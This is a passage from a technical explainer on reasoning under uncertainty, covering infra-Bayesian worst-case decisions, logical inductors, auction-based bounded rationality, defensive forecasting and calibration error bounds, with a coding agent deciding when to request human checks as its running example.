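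Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, agrees with Bob about the answers but allows any rule for how Omega picks the question. Whatever bets she plans, her credal set contains a distribution under which Omega picks the question she would get wrong. Her worst case is therefore −0.475 if she bets and 0 if she declines, so she declines.

"Dutch book" is a little strong, since Bob wins a quarter of the rounds. His situation is closer to losing to Skeptic. A Skeptic who bets against Bob's forecast that he has an even chance of being right would multiply its capital by 20 in about 23 rounds. That would discredit Bob's forecasts without showing him what to do, because any other single distribution of the same kind would also recommend a bet. A Bayesian can escape by adding the hypothesis that Omega's choice of question depends on how Bob will bet. According to the post, this commits Bob to an odd causal structure,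 but the hypothesis seems reasonable if Omega really can predict him.

### An update rule that remembers what did not happen

A plan that looked best in advance should still look best after an observation the agent had allowed for. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* explains that an agent with a single distribution meets this requirement, but one that reasons from a set of distributions can contradict its earlier plan.

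Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate the problem with a fair coin. The agent sees the coin and says "heads" or "tails", and it does not know which of two environments it is in. In COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that shows and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 whenever the coin shows tails, but when the coin shows heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". These are the expected rewards before the toss:

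| Policy | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Name the side that shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The agent should plan to always say "tails". If the coin then shows heads and the agent simply conditions each environment on this, either answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

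The remedy is to keep two extra numbers for each distribution. One is a weight, equal to the probability the distribution gave to the observation, so that a distribution that gave it 0.5 counts for 50 times as much as one that gave it 0.01. The other is an offset, equal to the expected reward from the branches that did not happen. The value of an action under each distribution is then

weight × expected reward from here on + offset.

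Here both weights are 0.5. The offsets, which come from saying "tails" had the coin shown tails, are 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" is worth 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75. The worst case is 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so the agent prefers "tails", as it did before the toss. To stay consistent in this way, it has to keep track of rewards in situations it knows it is not in. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses distributions with offsets to plan in finite problems, and stresses that the offset takes the theory beyond ordinary credal sets.

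The worst-case rule can also handle an environment that predicts the agent's policy. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone and leave a second box containing a thousand dollars. Diffractor and Vanessa split this into two environments, one for each prediction, and add a fictional rule that the agent gets an enormous reward if it proves the prediction wrong. Murphy picks the environment that is worse for the agent, which is therefore always the one whose prediction is right. The worst case is then a million dollars for taking one box and a thousand for taking both, so the agent takes one. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* applies related methods to several such problems, including some on which the standard causal and evidential decision theories fail.

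### Murphy's worst case and Skeptic's price

In the running-time game, Forecaster said only that a ticket paying x is worth 0, where x is between −1 and 1. An infra-Bayesian can express the same belief as the credal set of all distributions whose average is 0. The *upper expectation* of a payoff is its largest average under any distribution in the set. One distribution in the set gives probability 1/3 to x = 1 and 2/3 to x = −1/2. Under it, x averages 0 and the payoff x³ averages 1/3 − 2/3 × 1/8 = 1/4.

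Skeptic's price for x³ was also 1/4, the cost of covering it with 1/4 + 3x/4. That bet has an average of 1/4 under every member of the credal set, so no member can give x³ a higher average, and Murphy's worst distribution reaches this limit. *Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability* proves that some member of a credal set always attains the upper expectation if the payoff is continuous and the outcomes form a compact space, such as an interval with its endpoints. Frongillo's duality theorem gives the conditions under which the upper expectation equals Skeptic's price.

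The two theories use the upper probability differently. Suppose a slowdown of half a second or more carries a loss of 1, and a review that would prevent it carries a loss of 0.5. The upper probability of such a slowdown was 2/3, so the infra-Bayesian agent treats skipping the review as an expected loss of 2/3 and orders the review. Skeptic bets on the slowdown at that price. After ten slowdowns in a row, Skeptic's capital has grown at least 57-fold, which is very strong evidence against Forecaster. An infra-Bayesian agent with only this credal set would keep using it after the same ten slowdowns.

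A developer could let Skeptic test the credal sets on which the agent acts. The developer must then compromise on the size of the set. If it contains every distribution, Skeptic has no profitable bets and cannot discredit it, but the agent values each action at its worst conceivable outcome.

### Learning which guarantees hold

An agent with several credal sets has to learn which to rely on. Kosoy studied this for bandits, problems where an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the result of its pick. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) replaced the fixed distribution behind each option with a credal set. In each round, an adversary may choose any distribution that the true hypothesis allows.

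If an agent knew the true hypothesis but not the adversary's choices, it could guarantee an average reward of

V = the maximum over options of the minimum expected reward in that option's credal set.

Regret over T rounds is T × V minus the expected total reward. Suppose a patch has a chance of passing somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9 if the agent rewrites a function from scratch, and exactly 0.7 if the agent edits it. V is then 0.7, and an agent that always edits has no regret, even if rewriting would have passed 90% of the time. Low regret in this sense is therefore weaker than low regret against the best option in hindsight.

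Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a learner that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. It works when each credal set fixes certain linear relations between the chosen option and the average outcome, subject to some technical conditions. A simpler version of the learner shows the idea:

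1. Assume at first that very few average outcomes are possible, which makes every option look good.
2. Pick the option with the best worst case under the current assumption, play it for a block of rounds and average the results. (If the assumption allows no outcome at all for some option, play that one instead.)
3. If the average falls outside what the learner thought possible, widen the assumption to include it.

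This learner's regret grows roughly as T^(2/3), and the full version improves this to about √T. Over a million rounds, that is 10,000 versus 1,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors that may be large. No learner can beat √T in general, because the setting includes ordinary linear bandits, where that limit is known.

The amount of computation required is a serious objection. Kosoy and Pathak show that several small generalizations of their problem are NP-hard, and a real agent's problem is much more general than theirs. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends the approach to tasks with several steps. In one class of problems it studies, a hypothesis gives a recommended action for each state and a lower bound on the sum of the reward and a measure of where the action leads. It makes no predictions about other actions.

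The other common complaint is excessive caution. If the questioner picks questions by tossing a coin, Ingrid gives up 0.05 per round unnecessarily. She can avoid this if someone thinks to add the narrower hypothesis that the questioner is indifferent. A regret bound that covers every hypothesis in the class applies to each one that the environment satisfies, so she would eventually do nearly as well as the narrower hypothesis allows. Infra-Bayesianism still requires at least one hypothesis to be true, but a true statement about part of the world is much easier to find than a true description of all of it.

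### A market in mathematical claims

A coding agent is also uncertain about mathematics. A program's code determines whether it ever returns a negative number, but the agent may not have time to work out the answer. Bayesian coherence requires the agent to be certain of the answer anyway. A Skeptic with unlimited computing power would be just as demanding, since it could compute every answer and bet on it.

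In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) limit the bettors instead. On day n, the agent sets a price between 0 and 1 for a share in each sentence φ. The share is worth 1 if φ is true and 0 otherwise. A theorem prover slowly publishes the sentences it has proved. The bettors, called traders, are programs that compute their day-n orders in time polynomial in n.

Some shares may never pay out, so Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings in every "plausible world", meaning every assignment of true and false to sentences that is consistent, by propositional logic, with what the prover has published. Suppose the prover establishes "φ or ψ" but can never settle either sentence alone. A trader who bought 10 shares of φ at 0.20 and 10 of ψ at 0.30 has spent 5 and holds shares worth at least 10 in every plausible world. A trader *exploits* the market if its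 net worth over time, measured in all plausible worlds, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

Garrabrant and colleagues construct one as follows:

1. List all polynomial-time traders, and on day n consider the first n of them.
2. Make copies of each trader with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and shrink a copy's orders whenever they could lose more than its budget in some plausible world.
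3. Combine the copies into a single firm, giving trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). The firm's total losses can then never exceed 2.
4. Search for prices at which the firm's orders for the day gain at most 2^(−n) in any world.

Such prices exist because traders must state their orders as continuous functions of the prices. Suppose the firm wants to buy 3 × (0.6 − p) shares of φ at price p. At 0.6 it does not trade. If it would buy at any price, the agent charges 1, and buying at 1 cannot make a profit. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees suitable prices for all the sentences at once. The firm's gains over all days total less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If any trader could exploit the market, the firm would hold a fixed share of that trader's unlimited profits and lose at most 2 on the others. The firm's gains would then be unlimited, which contradicts the bound of 1. Defensive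 forecasting also chooses prices against a known bettor.

Traders' orders must vary continuously with prices because some sentences refer to their own price. If traders could buy the sentence "my price today is below 0.5" whenever its price is below 0.5 and sell it otherwise, no price would balance their orders. With continuous orders, the prices of a sequence of such sentences approach 0.5, so closely that no efficient trader can profit from guessing which side of 0.5 each price will fall on.

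### What the prices come to reflect

The price of every sentence provably converges, and the limiting prices obey the laws of probability, assigning 1 to every theorem and 0 to every contradiction. If a price kept swinging, a trader could profit from the swings without limit, as Vovk's Skeptic did from the forecasts that swung between 0.2 and 0.8.

A second theorem, called provability induction, concerns prices before the limit. Let φ₁, φ₂, … be theorems that a program can write out in polynomial time, though proving them may take far longer. Then

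the price of φ_n on day n tends to 1.

Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and the only way to prove this for input n is to run the program, which takes much longer than n days. A trader can buy "the output for n is 0, 1 or 2" whenever its price is below 0.99, wait for the proof, and reinvest. If prices this low kept appearing, the trader would exploit the market, so such prices must stop appearing. The prices therefore come to reflect the pattern long before the individual proofs arrive. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) makes the general point that if an efficient method can find a pattern that the prices do not reflect, a clever trader can use that method to make money.

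These traders, like Skeptic, discredit prices by making large gains from limited risk. But Skeptic sees each outcome at the end of the round and can use any strategy, however hard it is to compute. A trader has limited computing time, may never see its bets settled, and has to commit to a response to every possible price before the agent sets one. A logical inductor is also held to a looser standard than Forecaster. It may lose any finite amount to a trader, whereas a 20-fold gain by Skeptic discredits Forecaster at the 5% level.

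Traders also differ from the hypotheses in a Solomonoff mixture because they don't have to predict anything. If φ and "not not φ" have different prices, a trader can buy the cheaper share and sell the more expensive one without using the meaning of φ. In this way, many traders that each apply one simple rule can together correct a very large set of beliefs.

### Hypotheses that bid to recommend actions

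Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm produces probabilities but does not choose actions, and combining it with expected utility raises difficulties about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies the market idea directly to choices. The agent faces a series of decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and sees only the reward of the option it picks. A hypothesis pairs a recommended option with a promised reward.

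The agent auctions each decision. Each hypothesis recommends an action and promises a reward, and it can bid up to that amount but no more than its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Suppose one hypothesis recommends rewriting a function and promises 0.9, while another recommends editing it and promises 0.7. If rewriting succeeds only 60% of the time, the first hypothesis loses an average of 0.3 each time it wins with a bid of 0.9, until it can no longer outbid the second. If editing succeeds 70% of the time, the second breaks even on average when it bids 0.7. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance that shrinks over time but adds up to infinity, so one that lost its wealth through bad luck can bid again.

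Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent rational if it meets two conditions. First, the agent's reward estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis infinitely often predicts a higher reward than the agent estimates, the agent must have tested the hypothesis and found that the actual rewards fall short of the predictions by an ever-growing total. They prove that such an agent's average reward will eventually be at least L if some option always guarantees a reward of at least L and an efficient program can identify that option.

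The theory also covers a decision that has no consistent Bayesian answer. One option is safe and pays 1/2. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option, and 0 otherwise. An agent certain that it will choose the safe option should value the other at 1 and choose that instead, but an agent certain that it will choose the other should value it at 0 and choose the safe one. In the auction, the hypothesis "take the safe option and expect 1/2" always predicts its reward correctly. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely often, so it takes the safe option almost always. By the usual measure, the agent has a regret of 1/2 each time it does so, since the other option would have paid 1. Oesterheld and colleagues take this as a reason not to define rationality by regret, because no agent could have collected that 1 without randomness that the environment cannot predict.

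When two such agents play each other, they can learn to cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But the theorem allows almost any outcome that gives both players more than they could secure alone, so it does not imply that they will cooperate.

### Guarantees that may arrive too late

The theorems about logical inductors and auctions describe what happens eventually, but an operator may not be able to wait that long. A logical inductor could set absurd prices for its first million days, because finitely many bad days cannot give a trader unlimited profit. Ville's inequality and the Bayesian log-loss bound both apply to a record as short as 20 patches.

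No general formula gives the length of the wait. Suppose a program could calculate, for every provable sentence and every margin, a day after which the sentence's price stays within that margin of 1. One could then find out whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while watching its price. If the sentence is provable, the search eventually finds a proof. If not, the price has a limit below 1, so for some margin it will be too far from 1 after the calculated day. But no program can decide provability in general, so no program can calculate these days. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical and compare it to Solomonoff's ideal predictor rather than to working software.

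The auction can run much faster, taking only slightly longer than the slowest hypotheses in it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some extra time is unavoidable except in trivial cases. Their agent also needs experience before its choices are good, and it maximizes only the current decision's reward. A developer could use the auction to choose among several planning programs, but the theorems would not bound the number of failures along the way.

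### Claims that no observation can settle

An ordinary prediction market needs a date on which someone checks the answer. Some claims about software have no such date, such as "there is a release after which no build ever fails". A failure does not refute this claim, because builds may stop failing after a later release, and no run of successes proves it. In a logical inductor, the prices of such claims depend on what a particular formal theory can prove. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, object that this approach does not explain why the agent should trust that theory, and does not use the link between a claim about one case and the claim that some such case exists.

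Checking ever-larger finite samples does not solve the problem. For example, the claim that some number is at least as large as every other number is true of the numbers up to 10 and of those up to a million, but false when all numbers are included. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that for sufficiently complex claims, no computable payment rule can converge to 1 whenever the claim is true and 0 whenever it is false.

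They propose settling the bet with a game. The holder of a share in the software claim names a finite set of releases, and the opponent names a finite set of later builds. The share pays 1 if, for at least one named release, all the named builds that follow it pass. The market price is what traders will pay to play the holder's side. For the claim about the largest number, the opponent can always win by naming a number larger than any the holder chose.

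The price need not equal a trader's probability that the claim is true. If failures continue forever but are so rare that no opponent can find one, the holder will win even though the claim is false. The price then reflects what the players can demonstrate. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh connect this with constructivism, the view in the philosophy of mathematics that proving something exists requires being able to produce it.

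## Can calibration be guaranteed whatever the world does?

A logical inductor's prices eventually become accurate, but nobody can say how long this takes. Forecasting patches is easier because each outcome arrives before the next forecast. An agent can then keep its calibration error below a known bound after any number of rounds, without assuming anything about how the outcomes arise. However, a forecaster can meet some of these bounds and still be useless.

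### What a Bayesian expects and what an opponent can do

In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proved that Bayesians must expect to be calibrated. If an agent gives each of many patches a 0.7 chance of passing, it is certain that about 70% of them will pass in the long run. This follows from the law of large numbers, because under the agent's own probabilities the expected gap between outcome and forecast is zero for each patch. But the agent's certainty doesn't guarantee that its forecasts will match what happens. A forecaster in a desert who gives a 0.9 chance of rain every day is equally certain that it will rain on 90% of days.

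Three years later, the statisticians Oakes and Schervish showed that no deterministic rule is calibrated on every sequence of outcomes. To see why, imagine an opponent who knows the rule and makes each patch pass if the forecast is below 0.5 and fail otherwise. Every forecast misses by at least 0.5. Forecasts with the same value all miss in the same direction, so their errors never cancel. The usual measure of calibration error over T rounds is

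Σ over all announced values v of | Σ (y_t − v), summed over the rounds t with forecast v |,

where y_t is the outcome, 1 or 0. This opponent forces it to be at least T/2.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra avoided this problem in 1998 by randomizing the forecast. The opponent has to know the forecast before choosing the outcome. If the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 0.49 and 0.51, an opponent who knows about the coin but not how it will land can't be sure of picking the outcome farther from the forecast. They proved that a randomized forecaster can keep its expected calibration error over T rounds to the order of T^(2/3) on any sequence, so the expected error per round shrinks to zero as T grows.

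### Forecasting by correcting past errors

In 2005, Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Shafer introduced defensive forecasting, which prevents a given Skeptic from making any profit. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) presents the method as a way of correcting past errors.

The simplest goal is to make the average forecast match the overall frequency of the event. Let S be the sum of all past errors y − p, where p is the forecast. The rule is to forecast 1 when S is zero or positive, and 0 when S is negative. After one more round,

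new S² = S² + 2S(y − p) + (y − p)².

When the forecast is 1, S is not negative and y − p is 0 or −1. When the forecast is 0, S is negative and y − p is 0 or 1. The middle term is therefore never positive, and the last term is at most 1. So S² is at most T after T rounds, and the average error |S|/T is at most 1/√T.

Developers usually want forecasts that are right on average under particular conditions as well as overall. They can express these conditions as *features*, which are numbers that depend on the forecast p and on a context x that the agent sees beforehand, such as the length of the patch. If Φ(x, p) is the list of features, the agent computes a weighted sum of its past errors,

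S(p) = Σ [Φ(x, p) · Φ(x_s, p_s)] (y_s − p_s), over all past rounds s.

The dot product multiplies matching features and adds the results, so an error generally counts for more if it occurred under similar conditions. The agent then chooses its forecast in three steps:

1. If S(1) is zero or positive, forecast 1.
2. Otherwise, if S(0) is zero or negative, forecast 0.
3. Otherwise, S(0) is positive and S(1) is negative. If the features vary continuously with p, S(p) must be zero somewhere in between. Find that point by repeatedly halving the interval, and forecast it.

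In the betting game, S(p) is the number of tickets that one particular Skeptic would buy at price p. The three steps set the price much as a logical inductor does. The price is 1 if this Skeptic would still buy at 1, 0 if it would still sell at 0, and otherwise a price at which it doesn't trade. The Skeptic's profit, S(p)(y − p), is therefore never positive.

Suppose the features are the constant 1 and the forecast p itself. The agent has given ten patches a 0.2 chance of passing, and five of them passed. It has given ten others a 0.9 chance, and seven passed. The errors add up to +3 and −2, so

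S(p) = 3(1 + 0.2p) − 2(1 + 0.9p) = 1 − 1.2p.

This is zero at p = 0.83, which is the next forecast. That is the price at which this Skeptic stops trading. It is not an estimate in the ordinary sense, since only 12 of the 20 patches passed.

The earlier proof extends to any list of features. Let V be the list of totals Σ Φ(x_s, p_s)(y_s − p_s), and let |V| be its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Each round adds 2S(p)(y − p) + |Φ|²(y − p)² to |V|², and the first term is never positive. If |Φ| never exceeds M, then |V|/T is at most M/√T after T rounds.

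### Smooth calibration and random rounding

Exact calibration would need a feature for each possible forecast v, equal to 1 if p = v and 0 otherwise. These features jump at p = v, so S(p) can change sign without being zero, and step 3 fails. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) explains that the jumps also make calibration error very sensitive to small changes in the forecasts. If half of all events happen, a forecaster who always announces 0.5 has no calibration error. But changing each forecast by a different tiny amount puts every forecast in its own group and raises the error to about T/2.

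*Smooth calibration error* avoids this. It is the largest value of Σ f(p_t)(y_t − p_t) over all functions f that stay between −1 and 1 and are never steeper than 1, so nearby forecasts get nearly the same weight. Vovk showed in 2007 that defensive forecasting keeps this error at most on the order of √T without randomizing.

Ji and Gu also cite a deterministic forecasting rule from 2025. For any sequence of T outcomes, changing the rule's forecasts by at most 2√T + 1 in total would make them perfectly calibrated. For 10,000 patches, that is at most 201, or about 0.02 per forecast on average. An opponent who knows the rule can still prevent exact calibration, but only by exploiting differences too small to matter to most users.

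No forecaster can improve on the √T rate. Tosses of a fair coin don't prove this, even though the number of heads typically strays from its average by about √T. A forecaster who has seen too many heads can offset the surplus by forecasting slightly more than 0.5 for a while, which keeps the smooth error far below √T. Ji and Gu found an opponent that makes such corrections add calibration error of their own. It gives the event a probability of 0.5 + 3S/(4√T), where S is the sum of the forecaster's past errors. Over 10,000 rounds, a surplus of 20 events raises the probability to 0.65. The forecaster can then reduce the surplus only by forecasting above 0.65, which makes its high forecasts systematically too high. If S reaches √T/3 in either direction, the opponent repeats one outcome to the end so that S cannot shrink. Against this opponent, any forecaster has an expected smooth error of at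 least 0.058√T.

An agent can turn smooth calibration into exact calibration by rounding its forecasts at random. On a grid with steps of 0.05, it announces a forecast of 0.89 as 0.90 with probability 0.8 and as 0.85 with probability 0.2, so the average is still 0.89. The probability of announcing 0.90 rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the underlying forecast goes from 0.85 to 0.90, then falls back to 0 at 0.95. This probability is a continuous function of the underlying forecast, so it can serve as a feature.

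Perdomo and Recht bound the error at each grid point separately, but one can also bound the total. With N + 1 grid points and one such feature for each, the squares of the features never add up to more than 1, so |V| is at most √T. The sizes of N + 1 numbers add up to at most √(N + 1) times their length, here √((N + 1)T). The randomness of the rounding adds at most the same amount again on average, and the gap between underlying and announced forecasts adds at most T/(2N). The expected calibration error is therefore at most

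2√((N + 1)T) + T/(2N).

A finer grid reduces the second term but increases the first. With N near T^(1/3), both terms are of order T^(2/3), which is Foster and Vohra's rate. For a million forecasts and N = 100, the bound is about 25,100, or 0.025 per forecast. The opponent may know the underlying forecast but must choose the outcome before the rounding.

### The latest bounds on exact calibration

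The T^(2/3) rate remained the best known for more than two decades. In *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024) proved that some forecaster achieves an exponent slightly below 2/3, though they did not say how far below. They also proved that no forecaster can guarantee an error below the order of T^0.54389.

Dagan and colleagues achieve their improvement by cancelling errors more carefully. Suppose more than 70% of the events given a probability of 0.7 have happened. If the forecaster knows that the next event has only a 0.5 chance, it can announce 0.7 anyway, which on average improves the record at 0.7. They turn the problem of when to do this into a board game. Each cell stands for a small range of forecasts, and each sign written in a cell stands for an error that still needs correcting. One player points to an empty cell, and the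 other writes a plus or minus in it, after erasing any minuses to its left and any pluses to its right. They found a strategy for the second player that leaves a smaller share of the signs in place as the board gets larger.

Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, found a better strategy and proved the first explicit exponent below 2/3, about 0.66294. Ignoring constant factors, this reduces the bound for a million forecasts from 10,000 to about 9,500, while the lower bound is about 1,800. Their proof shows that a forecaster achieving this bound exists but gives no efficient way to run it. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*, gives an algorithm that also beats T^(2/3), but its running time is of order T^(7/2) log T. That is roughly 10^22 steps for a million forecasts, so developers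 are better off with the older methods for now.

### Acting on the forecasts

Perdomo and Recht also show how to choose features so that an agent can safely act on its forecasts. Imagine a second record with the same contexts and forecasts, in which the outcome of each round comes from a coin whose bias equals the forecast. The forecasts are *outcome indistinguishable* for a set of tests, in a term from Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, if every test in the set has nearly the same average on the real record as on the imagined one. For a test g(x, p, y), the real value in any round differs from the imagined average by

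[g(x, p, 1) − g(x, p, 0)] × (y − p).

If the bracket is a fixed combination of the features, defensive forecasting keeps the average of these differences below a constant divided by √T.

Losses can serve as tests. Let ℓ(a, y) be the loss from action a when the outcome is y, and let B be the largest difference that the outcome makes to the loss of any action. The agent always takes the action with the lowest expected loss according to its forecast. The developer gives it two features: the difference ℓ(a, 1) − ℓ(a, 0) for the action it would take at forecast p, and the constant B. Then, on any sequence of outcomes:

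- The agent's real total loss is at most B√(2T) more than its expected loss in the imagined record.
- Its expected loss in the imagined record is no more than that of any fixed action, because it takes the best action for each coin.
- The fixed action's expected loss in the imagined record is at most B√(2T) more than its real loss.

The agent's regret against the best fixed action is therefore at most 2B√(2T), with no assumption about the world. The bound holds even if outcomes depend on the forecasts.

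The first feature must vary continuously with the forecast, but in the coding example it doesn't. A human check has a loss of 1 and an unchecked failure has a loss of 5, so the agent stops requesting checks once its forecast passes 0.8. At that point, the difference the outcome makes to its loss jumps from 0 to 5. The developer can fix this by having the agent request checks at random, with a probability that falls steadily from 1 at a forecast of 0.79 to 0 at 0.81. This adds less than 0.01 per patch to the expected loss.

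The regret bound is useful only for long deployments. With B = 5, it is 1,414 over 10,000 patches, or 0.14 per patch, plus a small loss from the random checks. Over 20 patches it is 63, but checking all 20 would give a loss of only 20.

### A useless forecaster with almost no error

Suppose an agent uses the simplest rule on patches that alternately pass and fail, starting with a pass. S starts at 0, so the first forecast is 1. From then on, S is 0 after every pass and −1 after every failure, so the rule always repeats the last outcome, and every forecast after the first is wrong. Yet |S| never exceeds 1, so the average error is at most 1/T, which is better than the guaranteed 1/√T. After 20 patches, 19 forecasts have been wrong, but the forecasts add up to 11 passes, close to the actual 10.

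This rule fails exact calibration, because only one of the 11 patches it gave a probability of 1 passed. But an agent that always announced 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated on the same patches and would also miss the pattern. Like the forecaster who announces a 0.3 chance of rain every morning, it lacks *resolution*, the ability to give different probabilities to events that turn out differently.

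An agent can gain resolution from its context. Suppose one feature is 1 after a pass and 0 otherwise, and another is the reverse. The agent then keeps a separate error total for each situation. If we treat the start as following a failure, the agent makes only one mistake in the 20 alternating patches, on patch 2. According to *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026), Vovk used "resolution" for this kind of guarantee, in which errors average out across contexts as well as forecasts. Computer scientists now usually call it multicalibration.

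Context also matters when some errors are more harmful than others. Suppose an agent gives each of 100 patches a 0.9 chance of passing, and ten fail. Failure has a loss of 1 for 90 of the patches and 100 for the other ten, which are critical, so the forecasts imply a total loss of 109. The agent is perfectly calibrated whichever ten fail, but the actual loss is 10 if they are all minor and 1,000 if they are all critical. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, proves that if forecasts are calibrated separately at each level of stakes, expected utility correctly predicts the total utility someone receives. Comparing policies by expected utility then identifies the one that does best in practice.

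Regret bounds similarly depend on the comparison class. For the alternating patches, the best fixed forecast is 0.5, with an average squared error of 0.25. The rule "forecast 1 minus the last outcome" has an error of 0 after the first patch. An agent with low regret against fixed forecasts may still have an error near 0.25, but if the comparison class includes that rule, low regret requires the agent to eventually predict the pattern. With suitable features, Perdomo and Recht's method competes with every bounded linear function of the context. This class includes the rule if the context records the last outcome.

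### The prior behind the features

A Bayesian can object that choosing features or a comparison class is just choosing hypotheses under another name. In one case the two are exactly the same. Perdomo and Recht describe a version of defensive forecasting that competes with N experts. Under log loss, it gives each expert j a weight α_j proportional to the probability that the expert assigned to the past outcomes. It then looks for a forecast p such that

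Σ α_j q_j / p = Σ α_j (1 − q_j) / (1 − p),

where q_j is the expert's current forecast. The only solution is p = Σ α_j q_j, which is the forecast of a Bayesian with equal prior weights. The regret bound, ln N, is also the same as for the Bayesian mixture.

If one expert always forecasts 0.9, the other always forecasts 0.7, and 14 of 20 patches have passed, this method gives 0.71 for patch 21, as the Bayesian operators did. By contrast, an agent that had forecast 0.9 for all 20 patches and then switched to the simplest rule would forecast 0 for patch 21, because its forecasts added up to 18 passes and only 14 occurred. It would keep forecasting 0 until four more patches had passed. A Bayesian would find this absurd, because someone who thinks the chance is about 0.7 should say so, whatever errors they made earlier.

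This is a good argument against using the rule to estimate the chance that a patch will pass. But the 0.71 is reliable only if one of the experts is reliable, and low log loss does not guarantee low regret on the decision whether to check patches. Defensive forecasting lets a developer put that decision's losses directly into the features. A developer who also wants smooth calibration can add the features it requires, and both guarantees will hold with somewhat larger constants. The choice of features still determines what the agent can learn, as a prior does.

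### Competing with combinations of simple rules

The comparison class can include many simple rules and all their weighted combinations. Boosting combines individually weak rules, usually by training many copies of a learning program. *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) introduces the Defensive Booster, which trains only one. In each round, this learner looks for a simple rule that is correlated with the forecaster's errors. The forecaster then picks a probability at which a Skeptic cannot profit by betting on that correlation or on a correlation between the errors and the forecasts. With these two tests, S(p) is a straight line, so the agent can find its zero with a single division. Noarov and Roth do not require full calibration, because calibration error cannot be kept within the order of √T.

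On any sequence of T rounds, the forecaster's average squared error exceeds that of the best bounded-size combination of the simple rules by at most a constant divided by √T. A stronger guarantee applies if, for every weighting of the rounds that isn't concentrated on too few of them, some rule beats chance by a fixed margin. The forecaster's errors then fall to a level that depends on how concentrated the weights are allowed to be.

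If the errors stay high, the developer needs better rules or inputs. When each round is weighted by |y − p|, the size of its error, no simple rule does noticeably better than chance, so a better way of combining the existing rules and inputs would not be enough.

Noarov and Roth tested the method on four real series of yes-or-no events: whether bank clients take out a deposit, which way electricity prices move, whether flights are late and whether an office is occupied. The table gives average squared errors.

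| Method (number of learners) | Bank | Electricity | Airlines | Occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One learner without boosting (1) | 0.0845 | 0.1957 | 0.2190 | 0.0396 |
| Best standard booster for each series (100) | 0.0791 | 0.1007 | 0.2094 | 0.0103 |
| Four standard boosters combined (400) | 0.0790 | 0.1006 | 0.2094 | 0.0101 |
| Defensive Booster (1) | 0.0800 | 0.0772 | 0.2094 | 0.0071 |

The Defensive Booster was clearly best on two series, tied on one and slightly behind on the other. The standard boosters took 20 to 66 times as long per round. Noarov and Roth fixed all settings in advance instead of tuning each method to each series, so tuning might change the gaps. The airline results show the limits of a relative guarantee. Always announcing 0.5 would give an error of 0.25, so none of these methods learned much about which flights would be late.

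A low average error over a whole deployment can hide a bad stretch, for example after a library update. Noarov and Roth therefore give a variant whose guarantees hold on every interval at once, up to logarithmic factors. On the real series, the variant runs 16 to 20 learners, each over a different time scale, and it reduced the errors further on every series except the bank data. On insect-sensor data with five kinds of deliberate change, it improved on the basic version for four kinds and roughly tied for the fifth.

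### From yes-or-no events to whole distributions

Many agents have to forecast more than a yes-or-no event. A language model, for example, gives a probability to every word or word fragment (token) that might come next. *Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) extends outcome indistinguishability to such forecasts, and to forecasts of numbers and lists of numbers. With many dimensions, finding a single forecast that stops Skeptic from profiting can be computationally intractable. The paper's algorithm instead finds, in polynomial time, a probability distribution over forecasts that keeps Skeptic's average profit small.

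When a model predicts next tokens, the tests can be all linear functions of a fixed numerical summary of the preceding text. If the summary and the test both have length at most 1, the average gap between the real tokens and the model's probabilities after T tokens is at most 4/√T, or 0.04 after 10,000 tokens. This holds even if an adversary chooses the text. Farina and Perdomo prove these bounds but report no experiments.

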